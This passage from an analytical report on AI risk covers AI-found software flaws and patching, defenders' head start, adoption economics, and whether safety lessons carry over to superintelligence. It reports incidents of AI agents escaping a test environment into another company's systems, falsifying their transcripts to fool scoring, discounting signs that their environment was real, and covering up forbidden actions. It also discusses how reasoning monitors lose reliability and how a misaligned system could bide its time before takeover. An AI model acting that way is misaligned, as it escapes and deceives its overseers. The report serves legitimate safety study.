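4. Someone publishes the details, normally 90 days after the discovery or about 45 days after the patch.
5. Users install the patch.

Nearly every step needs people, and far fewer flaws reached the later ones. These were the numbers for serious open-source flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
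| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers confirmed they were also serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for the reports directly. Others asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to write patches.

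Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers using a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws.

### What changed at the companies with access

Mosk studied what early access did for the companies that had it. His data cover all 177,104 software flaws publicly disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. The records give the date, the affected products and often who found the flaw. He combined these records with two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

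Mosk mainly compares 13 companies that had access to Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies, over the six months before and after the launch. The Chinese companies make similar products and couldn't use Mythos Preview at any point. Mosk also added nine Russian companies, but they had disclosed only 10 flaws that year, so they hardly affected the result.

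He compared the growth in one group's disclosures with the growth in the other's. If disclosures tripled at the companies with access and rose by half at the others, he would credit access with a doubling, because 3 / 1.5 = 2. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally. His model is

ln(1 + *N*) = company's usual level + effect of the month + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws a company disclosed in a month, and access is 1 if the company had Mythos Preview and 0 if it didn't. He estimated *β* at 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by about *e*^0.784, or 2.2. That is roughly 36 more flaws per company each month, compared with an earlier average of 29.

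| Outcome | Change at companies with access |
|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | 2.2 times as many |
| High-impact flaws | 2.5 times as many |
| Time taken to fix reported flaws | No detectable slowdown |
| Share of flaws that attackers used within a month | Down by about two thirds, from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws that attackers used | No detectable change |

Several checks suggest that access caused much of the increase. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and when Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. At the average company, the number of published flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The companies probably weren't just clearing a backlog, because the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

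Some of the benefit may have spread to companies without access. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Mosk warns that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

The size of the main effect is less certain. Anthropic chose its partners, and large American companies might have found more flaws anyway. When Mosk compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was about 40% instead of 120%. That comparison had to stop in May, before any of the 26 could have joined, so it leaves out the months when the effect was largest.

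Chinese law also complicates the comparison, because companies there must report flaws to a ministry within two days and can't freely share them abroad. If officials had become stricter after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and made the partners look better. But Mosk found that after the launch, Chinese companies published about 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. Public data still can't show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

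Only about a third of the additional flaws were definitely found by the companies' own staff. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled even though the outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview, so something else probably contributed, perhaps better public AI tools.

Attackers used about 6.5 of the companies' newly published flaws each month, both before and after the launch. The share they used fell because the companies published more flaws, so the fall doesn't show that anyone prevented attacks. For example, if the companies publish 350 flaws in a month, 6.5 is 1.9% of them, but if they publish 700, it is 0.9%.

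Mosk calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Only 13 companies had access, so the estimate may be less precise than it looks. Attacks on newly published flaws are also so rare that his data could rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise or fall. A real reduction might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before April.

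The result is still somewhat reassuring. Publishing a flaw helps attackers find it, and the companies published more than twice as many flaws, but attackers don't seem to have used the additional ones.

### Why the public ledger shows only 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, is much less impressed. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217, or 0.6% of the total, as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

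Some of the findings may not be worth fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 of the published reports. They decided that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones, and they hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

The rise in duplicates is more worrying. There were 2 in September and more than 1,600 by November, as other people reported or fixed the same flaws. If well-meaning researchers can independently find flaws that haven't been patched yet, attackers may be able to as well.

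But the ledger leaves out most of Project Glasswing, because it covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scanned and not the partners' work on their own products. The Hacker News reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source scanning produced about 5,500 verified flaws by October. Anthropic considers the partners' figure an undercount, because only some partners answered its survey.

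The 0.6% also compares fixes with all findings, including the many that nobody has checked. The 217 fixes are equal to about 4% of the 5,500 verified flaws. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

So Mosk and VulnCheck can both be right. Mosk's companies employ security staff, control their own code and can send updates to their customers. The ledger mostly tracks reports sent to volunteers who were already overloaded. Mosk also counts only published flaws, which usually come with a patch, so his data leaves out flaws still waiting for one.

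The companies may also have a long queue of flaws to fix. The increase Mosk measured comes to about 470 flaws a month across all 13 companies, but Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Some of those may be in internal systems and never get a public record. Mosk suggests that many of the others may be held up by the companies' limited capacity to fix them.

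### The risks of patching in a hurry

Organisations could shorten the queue by patching faster, but a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In October, defenders faced a wave of critical disclosures that became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain.

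Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

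That is only one case, but it shows why organisations test a patch before installing it, even when an attacker might use the delay. AI could write more of the patches, as it already does for many Glasswing partners. People would still have to review them, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### How long the head start lasted

The partners had a short lead over other AI companies' customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Glasswing, and AISI counted both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Mythos Preview was still clearly ahead at writing exploits, scoring 57 to GPT-5.5's 41 on one test.

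By late July, four publicly released models with private parameters had completed the simulated network attack, according to UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best of the four succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, at least twice as often as Mythos Preview had in April. But the institutes switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary criminal would have found the models less useful.

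Open-weight models matter more to attackers, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best private models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a similar gap using different tests.

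Two open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot show how the gap closed. Kimi K3, released in July, completed the network attack once in ten attempts. It never took full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and anyone could download it from November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three harder simulations it matched a model Anthropic had released in June.

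If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the launch partners' head start over people using open-weight models lasted about seven months. Partners who joined in June had about five months, and companies that never got access had none. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived slightly earlier than expected.

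The best private models have improved as well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI hadn't deliberately left a way in. Defenders with access to such models have a new lead over people using open-weight ones. But the new models may also find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders have to start checking and patching again.

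### What seven months can buy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's important software contains 8,000 serious flaws that a new model could find. Defenders find 1,000 a month and fix 400, and they have the model seven months before attackers do. When fixing is slower than finding,

flaws fixed = fixes per month × months of lead

| Situation | Found per month | Fixed per month | Months of lead | Fixed in time | Still open |
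|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 400 | 7 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Find flaws twice as fast | 2,000 | 400 | 7 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Fix flaws twice as fast | 1,000 | 800 | 7 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| Get three more months | 1,000 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The defenders already find more flaws than they can fix, so a better model for finding flaws would make no difference here, but more maintainers would help a great deal. The table overstates the protection, because it counts a flaw as closed when the patch is ready. If users take two months to install each patch, only the patches from the first five months protect anyone in time. In the starting case, those patches fix 2,000 flaws, a quarter of the total.

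Fixing most flaws may still leave most organisations vulnerable, because an attacker might need only one. Suppose a company's network has ten such flaws and each has a 90% chance of being fixed in time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are fixed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of such companies would still have at least one way in, although attackers would have to work harder to find it.

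### Biological defences take longer to install

A software company can write a patch once and copy it to millions of computers, but most biological defences require people to make, deliver and install something physical.

DNA screening is the closest to software, since a supplier can update its program quickly. But screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, and in 2026 the Singapore Consensus still treated worldwide screening as a goal.

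Vaccines are slower. Even Operation Warp Speed took nine months to produce one, two months longer than a seven-month head start, and health workers then still had to give it to people. Researchers also usually need to identify the pathogen before they can design a vaccine.

Air cleaning avoids that last problem, because it can remove pathogens that nobody has identified. But someone has to buy, install and maintain the equipment in each building, and in 2026 IFP was still asking for proposals to develop it.

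Biological attackers also have to do physical work, which may give defenders more time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence than a written test of a model's knowledge, because the participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. But the models dated from mid-2025, and much better ones now exist. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. The participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist might already have the practical skills and lack only the specialised knowledge that AI can supply.

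If practical skill still holds attackers back, defenders' head start in biology could be longer than the gap between AI models. Governments would need the extra time because biological defences are much slower to put in place.

### When a head start is enough

A head start protects people if it lasts longer than it takes to find, check and fix flaws and install the fixes. A partner that found a flaw in April, patched it in two weeks and persuaded its customers to update within two months was safe from that flaw long before November, but a volunteer who received a hundred reports in September probably wasn't. Developers who plan another Glasswing could therefore pay for maintainers and testers before more scanning. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

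It also helps if the protection lasts. A patched flaw stays closed whichever model the attacker uses, so each round of patching can leave fewer flaws for the next, as long as programmers don't add new ones just as fast. Anthropic hopes that developers will eventually use AI to catch flaws before they release a program, which would give defenders a permanent advantage. Air cleaning has a similar appeal because it works against many pathogens and people can install it before a dangerous AI model exists.

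The defenders must also have the capability first, but they may not when the danger comes from AI itself. Glasswing was a race against human attackers who had weaker models. If the most capable model tries to escape its developer's control, it already has every capability the defenders were hoping to use. Their only head start is then the work they finished with earlier, weaker models.

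## Whether lessons from safer systems carry over to superintelligence

Work on weaker AI systems protects people from a superintelligence only if its lessons still apply. Supporters of safer kinds of AI and supporters of Plan A's stages both rely partly on those lessons carrying over. But some lessons from a weak system are true only because the system is weak, and it can be hard to tell in advance which ones.

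### An economic case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model economy, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.

The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which would be a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others cannot. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

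Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

where the loss covers all future years. The left side grows as the technology improves, and the chance of a disaster falls for as long as nothing goes wrong. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore switch first.

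In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If no disaster happens, their formula gives roughly these dates:

| Yearly improvement in the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
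|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

In both cases, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Surprisingly, the economy should take longer to finish adopting the better technology, partly because the possible damage grows along with the technology. Also, when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years of delay lose little of it.

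Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A tax on all use of AI would delay adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors can use the technology freely and high-damage sectors have to wait until a set date.

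In this model, low-damage sectors adopt the technology first. This is close to starting with safer applications, but the reason is different from the one supporters usually give. People in the model learn as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Low-damage sectors go first because they have less to lose, and other sectors learn nothing from their experience. The model also assumes that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster but is no more likely to cause one, which poorly describes the step to superintelligence.

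Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They note that early adoption might increase the risk or might teach people how to use the technology safely, and they leave both possibilities to later research.

### Learning by using the technology

People learn more from starting with safer applications if they learn about harm by using AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing.

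His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share of the economy, *x*, that adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that people discover this during the first period is also *x*. If *μ* is the original chance that AI is harmful and nobody discovers any harm, that chance falls to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / (*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*)

The planner learns nothing if nobody adopts AI, but knows that AI is safe if the whole economy adopts it and no harm appears.

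As an invented example, suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the harm would subtract 3, and the chance of harm is 35%. Using AI everywhere then loses 0.05 per period on average, so a planner who couldn't learn would never adopt it. The table gives the expected result for a planner who can learn, with both periods weighted equally.

| | Adopt nowhere | Adopt in half the economy, then decide | Adopt everywhere, then decide |
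|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop using AI | 0 | +0.28 | +0.60 |
| People can't stop using AI | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

If people can stop using AI after adopting it, the planner should adopt it everywhere at once. The planner loses 0.05 in the first period but has a 65% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second. If people can't stop, a limited trial is better, because a bad result leaves only half the economy unable to stop using it.

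Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman when adoption is reversible, and a more cautious one when it isn't. In his 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

He thinks laboratory tests work well where the real world behaves like the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. For example, a social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but have broad effects on behaviour once everyone uses it. He would also fund several different approaches to building AI, because discovering a harm is much less useful if no alternative is ready.

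His argument fits misinformation or lost jobs better than an AI takeover, because learning by doing requires a second period in which people have survived the harm and can act on what they learned. He also models a single technology whose harmfulness never changes, but AI developers replace their systems every few months and need to know whether experience with one system applies to the next.

### What three quiet years can show

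Suppose a new type of AI system is equally likely to be safe or hazardous, and a hazardous one has a 20% chance each year of causing a visible accident. Three years pass without one. A safe system would certainly have produced that record, and a hazardous one would have produced it with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. By Bayes' rule,

chance that it is hazardous = (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 34%

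If a system has a 50% chance of having a hazard, and that hazard would have a 20% chance of causing an accident each year, three years without an accident would reduce the chance that the hazard exists to about 34%. Ten years would reduce it to about 10%. People can learn faster by using the system in more places, which is a good reason to use low-risk AI widely. If the hazard had an independent 20% yearly chance of causing an accident at each of ten sites, three years without an accident at any of them would reduce the chance that it exists to about 0.1%.

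Now suppose the hazard appears only above a level of capability that nobody has tested. Below that level, safe and hazardous systems behave identically, so both were certain to have three quiet years. The chance of a hazard stays at 50%, and adding more sites wouldn't change it.

People usually don't know which kind of hazard they face. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe, a 25% chance of being hazardous at every level, and a 25% chance of being hazardous only above the level tested. Three years without an incident reduce the chance that it is hazardous at every level to about 15%, but raise the chance that it is hazardous only above the tested level to about 28%, because an incident-free record is more likely in the second case. The total chance of a hazard falls only from 50% to 43%, and no number of further years without an incident can bring it below a third.

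The calculation also assumes that people notice accidents. If they miss half of them, a hazardous system has only a 10% yearly chance of a visible accident, and three years without one reduce the chance of a hazard from 50% to 42%. Experience with safer systems therefore provides less evidence when monitoring is poor.

### Observing harm and then fixing it

Developers often release an ordinary product, see what harm it causes and then fix the problem. Staged deployment is a more careful version, in which a developer gives a new system to a few users or uses it for low-stakes tasks, and expands its use only if the results are good. An electricity company could let an AI agent manage one district before letting it manage the whole grid. If the agent overloaded a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, the company could correct the problem before it caused a national blackout.

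In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind would handle much more capable AI. They recommend staged deployment for mistakes, in which the AI doesn't know it is causing harm. But they don't think people can wait to observe harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. They call this an "evidence dilemma", because researchers have to prepare protections before they have clear evidence that AI can cause such harm.

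They would therefore prepare for dangers they can foresee, using methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They would try to train the AI to be aligned, but also monitor it and limit its access in case the training failed.

They still expect to learn from one model to the next. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort increase gradually. Developers can then check whether their methods still work on each new, slightly more capable model. They think developers would very probably miss some major problem if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human work.

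Shah and colleagues plan only for the next several increases in scale and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. The most capable systems they consider match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They explain how to learn as AI advances towards superintelligence, but they don't claim that today's methods will work on a superintelligent system.

### The first attempt

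Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the final increase in capability is the one that matters. However many weak systems people test, they will eventually build the first one that could overpower them. Alignment methods have to work on that system the first time, because nobody could try again after a failure. All the testing happens before the danger begins, on AIs that can't take over.

A space probe presents a milder version of the problem. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't repair the probe after launch. They also understand the physics of space well, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. A superintelligence might also behave differently during tests in order to pass them, which a probe can't do.

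A misaligned AI system might be a hidden hazard. If it is too weak to take over, it has good reason to behave well, since its developer could detect misbehaviour and retrain it. A long record of good behaviour could therefore come from an aligned system or from a misaligned one that is waiting until it can take over, and the record would not help us tell which.

The main reply is that capability rises in small steps, so the first system able to overpower people will closely resemble the last one that couldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches superintelligence in 20 steps, and that at each step there is a 2% chance that safety methods fail in some new way. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. But if people can notice and recover from any failure in the first 18 steps, only a failure in the last two can cause a catastrophe, and the chance of one is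 about 4%. People would still face a first attempt with a system able to overpower them, but they could learn from earlier failures they survived.

This works only if the last steps are about as safe as the earlier ones. The last steps are much more dangerous if a misaligned system has been waiting for an opportunity. With a 50% chance of failure at each of the last two steps, the chance of catastrophe would be 75% even if the first 18 were safe. A small increase in capability can also create a large new opportunity. A system that almost manages to break out of a data centre is harmless in practice, but a slightly more capable one might escape.

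The steps in capability may also come too quickly. Shah and colleagues assume that capability rises gradually as computing power and research effort increase, but not that it rises gradually over time. If AI did most of the research, several steps might happen in a month, before people had worked out what went wrong at the first. The argument for learning from each step is therefore much stronger if developers also limit the pace.

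So much depends on whether serious failures appear in a milder form first. In 2026 some did.

### What the 2026 incidents taught

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. The harm happened during a test, which is supposed to be a safe way to learn about a model. People learned several things from the incident with little damage.

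Some of the lessons were about ordinary precautions. In its report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun the event to check OpenAI's estimate, but monitoring every test of a capable agent is an easy lesson to apply.

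Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. Developers could avoid losing access in this way by keeping a copy of any model that causes an incident.

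The transcripts that people used to study the failure weren't fully reliable either. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete them, because they believed something would read them to score their work. According to Henry, METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

The incident also showed that alignment training carried over unevenly to a new situation. The agents didn't try to manipulate people into giving them access. But Pachocki writes that they clearly failed to avoid other actions outside their task, which went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

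He describes a weakness in each of the two main methods of alignment training. The first method, rewarding a model for behaving well, is very effective on average but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. The second builds on the good behaviour described in the text a model first learns from. A model trained this way can start out reasoning well, but enough further training on very hard tasks can teach it to bend that reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to align a modest system and then make it more capable, since the further training could undo the alignment.

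*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a September report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* research page, covers tests in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

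Behaviour that is acceptable only in a simulation can carry over to the real world. The incidents also make test results harder to interpret, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use, as the models in these incidents seem to have done. It may also behave better if it expects someone to grade it.

The incidents support the small-steps reply in one respect, because serious failures appeared while people could still recover from them. Developers also seem able to improve alignment. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the incident, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in capability. These failures were fairly easy to recognise afterwards because the agents had broken into another company's computers, whereas a system that quietly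 weakened safety research wouldn't leave such an obvious trace.

### Monitoring that worked better on weaker models

Monitoring a model's written reasoning was one of the most useful techniques researchers developed on earlier systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described it as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper acknowledged that monitoring missed some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability.

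OpenAI had tried to protect the technique from the start. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

By September 2026 the technique was becoming less reliable. Pachocki blames this partly on models now mixing their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Other safety researchers had noticed the change too. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports their view that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper.

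Part of the cause seems to be general progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Models that were better at predicting text or had certain design changes solved problems better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Neither measure directly shows whether a monitor would miss something, and the researchers call both imperfect. Together, though, the results suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

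Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

This is the clearest case so far of a safety technique that carries over poorly. It worked because earlier models couldn't solve hard problems without writing down much of their thinking. It still has some use, since OpenAI considers it critical for studying Astra. But a developer who treated several years of success with it as evidence about superintelligence would make the mistake in the Bayesian example. A record of few detected problems also becomes less informative as monitors miss more of them.

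The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This depends on the system's actions and other evidence as well as its written reasoning. For *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how the ability to test, monitor and investigate AI might change. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor judges that people can usually catch today's AI systems when they deliberately misbehave, sometimes because the systems admit it. Taylor also judges that researchers can usually find a hidden goal in a model that was built to have one and is aware of it. But Taylor suspects that people may be "playing on easy-mode", because future models will be better at subverting oversight and will do work that humans find harder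 to understand.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, could make researchers less dependent on what the model writes. In principle, it could also show why a model behaves as it does, which is the kind of knowledge that carries over best. Engineers can predict how a bridge longer than any yet built will behave because they understand why shorter ones stay up. If researchers knew why a model was honest, they could ask whether the same cause would still operate in a more capable one.

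Full understanding of a model now looks a long way off. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break neural networks into parts that people can understand and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools for this translation in its monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

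One motive for the change was the decline of reasoning monitoring. Another was the need to investigate real misbehaviour, which Lindsey says has included attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why a model did something, investigators often need to know what it was computing at the time.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to directly solving practical problems. Henry quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length. The July incident involved that kind of behaviour. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on it and found no sign that anyone had examined the model's internal activity.

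As models write down less of their reasoning, the new tools could recover some of the information people are losing. Researchers can test the tools on models with known faults, and a tool that detects deception in several generations of models would deserve more trust than one tested on a single generation. But a more capable model may represent its plans in a way that an existing tool translates badly, and the translation could still read fluently. Without a theory of why the tool works, researchers have to retest it on each new model, which they can do only once that model is built.

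## Whether developers and states will keep to a safer order

Retesting safety tools on every new model takes time, so a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Every plan for a safer order has this problem. Some critics go further and deny that anyone can change the order.

### Is the order already fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

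They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, both societies had irrigation, currency, street grids and tax collectors. AI seems to fit the pattern, since they estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

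The most economically valuable of the possible technologies then wins. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to have the same advantage in almost every job. They conclude that agents able to replace workers will beat tools that only assist them, and that any country that refuses these agents will fall far behind. If they are right, nobody can put off general-purpose agents for long in favour of safer kinds of AI.

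But they concede that people may be able to delay a valuable technology even if people can't give it up. Supporters of a safer order mostly want a delay, and it needn't be long. GPT-4 came two years after the necessary computing power became available, a gap more than three times as long as the head start that Project Glasswing gave its first partners. Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but not what happens when a government funds one field and neglects another.

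Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up, replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies often leave useful inventions unused. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built wide, straight roads, but they had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He also points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no financial return, so some inputs to modern AI arrived early because people chose to fund them.

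Other cases show when people have managed to change a technology's timing.

| Technology | What people did | Similar to AI | Different from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Held it back worldwide | Many countries could attempt it | Any competitive advantage would take decades |
| Nuclear power | Nearly ended it in the United States | Large benefits and a fear of accidents | Other fuels could replace it |
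| Nuclear weapons | Slowed their spread | A huge military advantage | They need rare materials |
| Strong encryption | Tried to restrict it and failed within five years | Anyone can copy software | It never needed large data centres |
| Renewable energy | Subsidised it until it could compete | A safer substitute for something profitable | The harm built up over decades |
| Moon landing | Paid for it long before any market would have | Two rival powers were racing | Few customers were waiting for it |

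Cloning and nuclear power are weak precedents for holding back agents, because the people who gave them up lost little. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and say nuclear weapons are the real test. That record is mixed, since nine countries have nuclear weapons but many more could have built them. Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons as long as training it requires rare chips in large buildings, but once somebody publishes a model's parameters, it is more like encryption software, which anyone can copy.

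The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinists treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed, when it has been growing. A civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its technologies. Humanity may eventually reach that point, but this is little help if the important choices come in the next few years.

### When better protection leads to more risk

Even if people can develop protective technology sooner, developers may respond by building something more dangerous, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully, though some later studies found little or no effect.

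A simple model shows how strong it could be. A developer chooses its AI's capability, *C*, and other people determine the level of safety technology, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so doubling both leaves the risk unchanged. The developer gains *C* if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. It therefore maximises

*C* × exp(−*C*/*S*)

For each unit added, a small increase in capability raises the prize by a proportion 1/*C* and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal, at *C* = *S*. The chance of survival is then exp(−1), or about 37%, however good safety technology becomes. If *S* rises from 10 to 20, the developer doubles the AI's capability and the chance of survival stays the same.

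This result depends on three strong assumptions: the developer values a world without its AI at zero, the same as a catastrophe; more capability always brings proportionally more benefit; and nothing limits how far the developer can raise capability. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of survival when each assumption is changed.

| Safety technology | Basic model | Developer values a world without its AI at 5 | Capability capped at 10 | Benefits level off |
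|---|---|---|---|---|
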